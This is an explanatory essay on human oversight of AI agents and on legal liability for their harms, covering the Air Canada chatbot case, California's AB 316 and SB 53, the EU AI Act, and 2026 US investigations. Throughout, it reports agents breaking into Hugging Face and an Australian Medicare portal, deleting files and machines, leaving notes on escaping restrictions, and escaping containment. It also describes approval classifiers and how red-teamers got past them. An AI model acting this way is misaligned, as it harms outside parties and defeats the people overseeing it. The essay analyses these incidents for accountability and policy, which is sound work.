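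The proposals take time, and early evidence suggests that people tend to dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. That adds to the competitive pressure to leave such measures out.

### The person nearest the accident

When a nominal overseer fails, that person often takes the blame for the system's failure despite having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents are being put in this position.

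Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that supplied parts of the system blamed the way officers had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. But the chief and the suppliers, not the officers, had put the system into use, and the chief had himself acknowledged that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

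Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, so they were not blameless. Whether someone is a moral crumple zone depends on how much power they had to prevent the harm. A user who turns off an agent's isolation makes a real choice, at least if she understands what the isolation does. An employee who approves a bad command after 50 harmless ones nominally has a choice, but Anthropic's figures suggest that few people in that position would catch it. An organisation can fail in much the same way even when it has many overseers. At OpenAI, several groups of staff saw signs of trouble before the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody connected those signs in time.

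Green thinks that oversight that exists only on paper also does harm by making people comfortable with systems they should reject. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for instance, allowed judges to consult software that predicts reoffending as long as it did not determine the sentence. The software is useless if it never changes a sentence, but if it does, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. Green would rather have agencies publicly justify each system before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human checks work.

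### Limits that do not depend on attention

The studies show that people are bad at watching automated systems and approving their actions one by one. A defender of the deployment view can accept nearly all of this, because it supports narrower permissions and reversible actions without undermining the case for human control. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in 2025, when they rejected requiring approval for every action because the person would stop reviewing properly.

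The reply is convincing for many accidents. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a file, even if its user is too tired to watch it closely. If the file system holds changes in a staging area, the user can review the finished work as a whole when she has time and restore anything that should not have been deleted. Users may also welcome such limits. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible.

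But somebody still has to set the permissions, and the records from Claude Code show how often individual users loosen them. The reply works best, then, when the developer sets safe defaults or an employer sets limits that staff cannot remove for convenience. This moves human control from the user to people who have more time to think and can be asked to explain their choices.

Such limits cannot prevent some harms. Nobody can take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. The agent that measured a single fly broke no access rule and destroyed nothing, and a scientist who trusted its answer would have had no reason to undo its work. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was using internet access that its task required. In cases like these, people need a model that behaves better, or someone with the knowledge to check how the model did its work.

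For actions that are both necessary and irreversible, one person's approval is a poor final safeguard. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Adding an equally attentive reviewer who judged independently would raise that only to about 31 per cent (1 − 0.83²). People might read each request more carefully if there were fewer of them, but the experiment did not test that.

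The evidence is more favourable to automated checks that handle routine actions and pass a few difficult ones to a person. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier also makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificially constructed dangerous actions, it missed 7 per cent even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if the reviewer is an expert with time to study one important change, which is a very different situation from that of Anthropic's testers.

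A deployer can test how well her own staff catch dangerous requests by planting harmless imitations and counting how many they reject. If the staff miss most of the imitations, she has good reason to take the permission away from the agent, because another reminder to be careful is unlikely to help.

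## How law divides responsibility between developers and deployers

When an agent causes harm, courts and legislatures have to decide which person or company is responsible, often before engineers agree on the cause. Some of their rules depend on how people use a system, as the deployment view would suggest. Others apply to a model regardless of its use, which is closer to the predictability view.

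### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with that policy.

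Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was only a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

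The legal ground was *negligent misrepresentation*, which occurs when a company owes someone a duty of care and carelessly gives that person wrong information, and the person loses money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

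The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Small-claims rulings do not bind other courts, and Air Canada sent an employee to argue its side and failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. The airline also gave no information about what sort of chatbot it was using, which may have been a simple scripted program. Rivers therefore found a lack of reasonable care without hearing how anyone had built or tested the chatbot. His ruling settled who owed Moffatt money, but it does not show engineers how to prevent similar errors. He attributed the harm to the airline's decision to let the chatbot advise customers and did not mention who developed it.

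### California's ban on one defence

California has written the same refusal into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

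In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), legislative staff acknowledged that they knew of no defendant who had successfully used the argument the legislature was closing off. They gave Air Canada as an example of an attempt and quoted "separate legal entity" as the airline's own words, although Rivers was paraphrasing its position. The bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group Technet, accepted its aim but worried that courts might read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

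Under these exceptions, a developer can still make much of the forbidden argument in another form. Suppose someone sued in California over a break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal. The developer could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that no careful company would have expected a search for spending figures to end in a break-in. To judge that claim, a court would need evidence of how such agents usually behave when a website refuses them access. Under the predictability view, developers should collect this kind of evidence. AB 316 does not favor either view. It assumes only that every AI system has people behind it, and leaves the court to decide which of them was at fault.

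Criminal law is less suited to accidents caused by AI agents. According to Live Science, AI systems are not legal persons, and crimes commonly require knowledge or intent. If an agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to attack, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person who had that knowledge or intent. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, still doubts that a company can avoid responsibility just by blaming the AI. Texas has a similar problem outside criminal law. Its AI statute, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, focuses on intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts.

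### Two kinds of duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one set of duties that depends on use and another that depends on the model.

| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The system's intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants (Article 6) | The model's capabilities; more than 10²⁵ operations in training creates a presumption (Article 51) |
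| Developer's main duties | Manage risks, design for human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy and robustness (Articles 9, 14 and 15) | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure (Article 55) |
| Deployer's main duties | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system (Article 26) | None under Article 55 |
| Timing | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

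Under the rules on high-risk uses, two companies that use the same language model can have very different duties. A publisher that uses it to summarise novels has few, while an employer that uses it to rank job applicants must appoint people with the training and authority to override it, and must suspend its use if it appears dangerous. The Act thus treats harm as depending largely on the task, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though experiments with human reviewers suggest that awareness alone will not make overseers catch most errors.

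Article 9 also requires developers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer that cannot anticipate how its model will behave when used in recruitment will struggle to comply.

Employers do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet. These were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

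The Act requires developers to test models with *systemic risk*, including by trying to make them misbehave, even if every customer has a harmless use in mind. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that can come from the most capable general-purpose models and spread through the many products built on them. The preamble includes unintended problems of control among the risks to consider, so the legislators evidently thought that some dangers come from the model itself and not only from how customers use it.

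Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models (Article 91) and examine the models (Article 92). The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market (Article 93). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

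Neither set of duties fits the cases of 2026 well. An agent that deletes a programmer's home folder is not being put to a high-risk use. The Act exempts personal, non-professional activity, so a person who runs an agent as a private hobby does not count as a deployer. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market (Article 3), such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was on sale by then, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only three weeks later. The EU's duties do not vary with what a customer does, but they still depend heavily on the developer's decision to sell.

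### A state law that covers use inside the laboratory

California addresses this gap more directly in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk that covers their own use of their models, including the possibility that a model evades oversight.

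SB 53 also requires developers to send regular summaries of these internal assessments to the state's emergency services office. It has no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses and places no duty on an ordinary business that buys access to a model. It therefore ties danger more closely to the model and its developer than the EU's rules do.

But it defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control over a model within 15 days, but only if it causes death or injury. A separate rule on models that deceive their developers applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that neither the Hugging Face intrusion nor the Medicare breach met these tests. The law mainly requires disclosure, with penalties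 of up to $1 million per violation, and does not compensate people harmed by an agent.

### Carelessness, strict liability and what people could foresee

Compensation usually depends on older rules. Suppose an accountancy firm lets an AI agent tidy its clients' files, and the agent deletes one client's records. The client spends $50,000 rebuilding them and sues the firm.

Under *negligence*, the client has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand described the comparison behind this judgement as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

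B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Say that the firm could have bought software that holds deletions until someone accepts them, for $500 a year. If a careful firm would have put the chance of such a loss at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss was

0.001 × $50,000 = $50

and the firm acted reasonably in saving the $500. Suppose the developer then publishes tests that put the chance at 1 in 50. The expected loss becomes

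0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

and a firm that still leaves out the software is careless. Courts seldom have figures this neat, but the example shows what foreseeability does. The agent and its permissions have not changed, and the same decision has gone from reasonable to careless because people know more about the agent.

The law connects the two views through foreseeability. Better measurement of a model gives the deployer the information she needs to choose safe permissions, but it also makes it harder for her to claim that the harm was unforeseeable if she chooses badly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 described an agent that had deleted the wrong machines. A company that read this and still gave the model full access to its servers would struggle to argue that a similar deletion was unforeseeable, though few home users read such documents. The card is also evidence that OpenAI knew about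 this behavior.

Harm can be foreseeable even when an agent's exact behavior is unpredictable. Courts generally ask whether a careful person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not every step that led to it. A deployer may not know which folder an agent will delete but still know that agents with full access sometimes delete folders. A company that defends itself by stressing that its agent was unpredictable may therefore help the other side, since unpredictability is a reason to have put a safeguard in place.

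Under *strict liability*, the client would not have to prove carelessness. Whoever bears the liability pays the $50,000 even if nobody could have known the true probability. The rule is based on the assumption that the party who introduces a risk is best placed to reduce it or insure against it. It also gives that party a reason to find out how the agent behaves. A firm that fears only a negligence claim may hope to benefit from its ignorance, although a court can find that it should have run tests.

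Strict liability for products, the most common form, still requires a defect. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* describes how unsettled this is for agents in the United States. Courts would have to decide whether an agent is a product or a service, what counts as a defect in something designed to act on its own, and whether lost data is a harm that the law compensates. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive answers some of these questions. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes, so it would help someone who lost family photographs but not the accountants' client.

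Either rule can discourage openness, because a developer that records and publishes its model's failures creates evidence for people who sue it. But Baker Botts advises companies that use AI to keep records of testing and monitoring, because these may show that they took care. Whether records help or hurt a company depends on whether it acted on what it found.

### When each party controls only a part

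The accountants' client had one obvious firm to sue, but the security tests of 2026 involved several parties. The developer had trained the model, a contractor had designed the exercise, and a misunderstanding between them had left the internet connection open. The company that was attacked had weaknesses in its own systems. A commercial agent may also involve a business that customised the model and a user who switched off its safeguards.

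AB 316 stops each of these parties from blaming the model, but each can still blame the others. Suppose a company loses $100,000 in such an attack, and a jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the contractor and 20 per cent to the company itself for its poor security. The company would bear $20,000. The developer and the contractor may already have agreed in a contract which of them pays the rest, regardless of how the jury divides the fault between them.

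Such contracts can place the cost on a party that could do little to prevent the harm. Baker Botts points out that a deployer cannot use the autonomy defence even if it had little insight into how the model works. If its supplier has also limited its own liability by contract, a small business could end up paying for behaviour that only the developer had the means to discover. Access to evidence is also uneven. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI held the transcripts that explained their behaviour. The National Law Review argues for strict liability partly because it would shift the burden to the companies that hold such evidence.

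The AI Act is meant to place duties on whoever controls an AI system. Under Article 25, a business that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the developer's duties. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. These rules work if the changes are distinct enough to identify, but they are harder to apply to an agent whose setting changes as it works.

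A jury divides responsibility by judging how badly each party behaved, so it can assign 50 and 30 per cent even when nobody can separate the causes. For the same reason, a verdict establishes who is liable and how much they pay, but not whether retraining the model would prevent more harm than closing the network. Liability gives the losing party a reason to look for the better remedy, but engineers still have to work out which remedy that is.

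### The American investigations after July 2026

American officials have begun to apply these general rules to the agent incidents. On 3 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They accused the company of running its models "without reasonable controls or oversight" and said it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

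Their letter relies on foreseeability. They wrote that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks", citing press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from their tests. These reports were weak evidence, but OpenAI's own account later that month provided stronger evidence, including the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. They also described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key, but METR's investigation later called that motive into question. A claim of carelessness does not depend on the agents' reasons, so an error about motive would do little damage to it.

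The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with management's decisions. They list further inquiries by individual attorneys general in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. In a separate matter, a group of states sued OpenAI on 14 October over the safety of ChatGPT for children.

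In the Senate, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind the company's decisions by 1 October. He accused OpenAI of giving the outside investigators too little access, and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. In a separate letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every time the company's agents had escaped containment. He wants independent audits to be compulsory.

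The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, is conducting the inquiry with the most legal force. The inquiry became public on 30 September. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The National Law Review suggests the FTC could argue that a company acts unfairly if it fails to contain an agent that could foreseeably do harm, or deceptively if it overstates its safeguards in public.

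Deception may be easier to prove than unfairness, because the FTC could compare a company's public assurances with its internal records and would not have to explain why a model misbehaved. Unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. That requirement fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because the direct victim was a business and most of the agents ran on a model that nobody could buy.

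Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea of agents that simply "break loose" and thinks responsibility can lie with developers or users. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), he said in September that records showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. The agents were following instructions when they tried to pass their tests, but nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson can hold a company responsible without claiming that its agents were only following instructions, and he made that claim before his agency had demanded the companies' documents.

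On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The same day, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony. None of the American inquiries appears to have produced a public finding of liability by the start of December.

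The Senate's inquiry may come under new leadership before it reaches a conclusion. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to issue subpoenas, from 3 January 2027. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship. Maggie Hassan, who will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans to devote one of her first hearings to the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). She announced the hearing after government investigators got four leading chatbots to plan terrorist attacks, so it may focus on misuse rather than the July intrusion.
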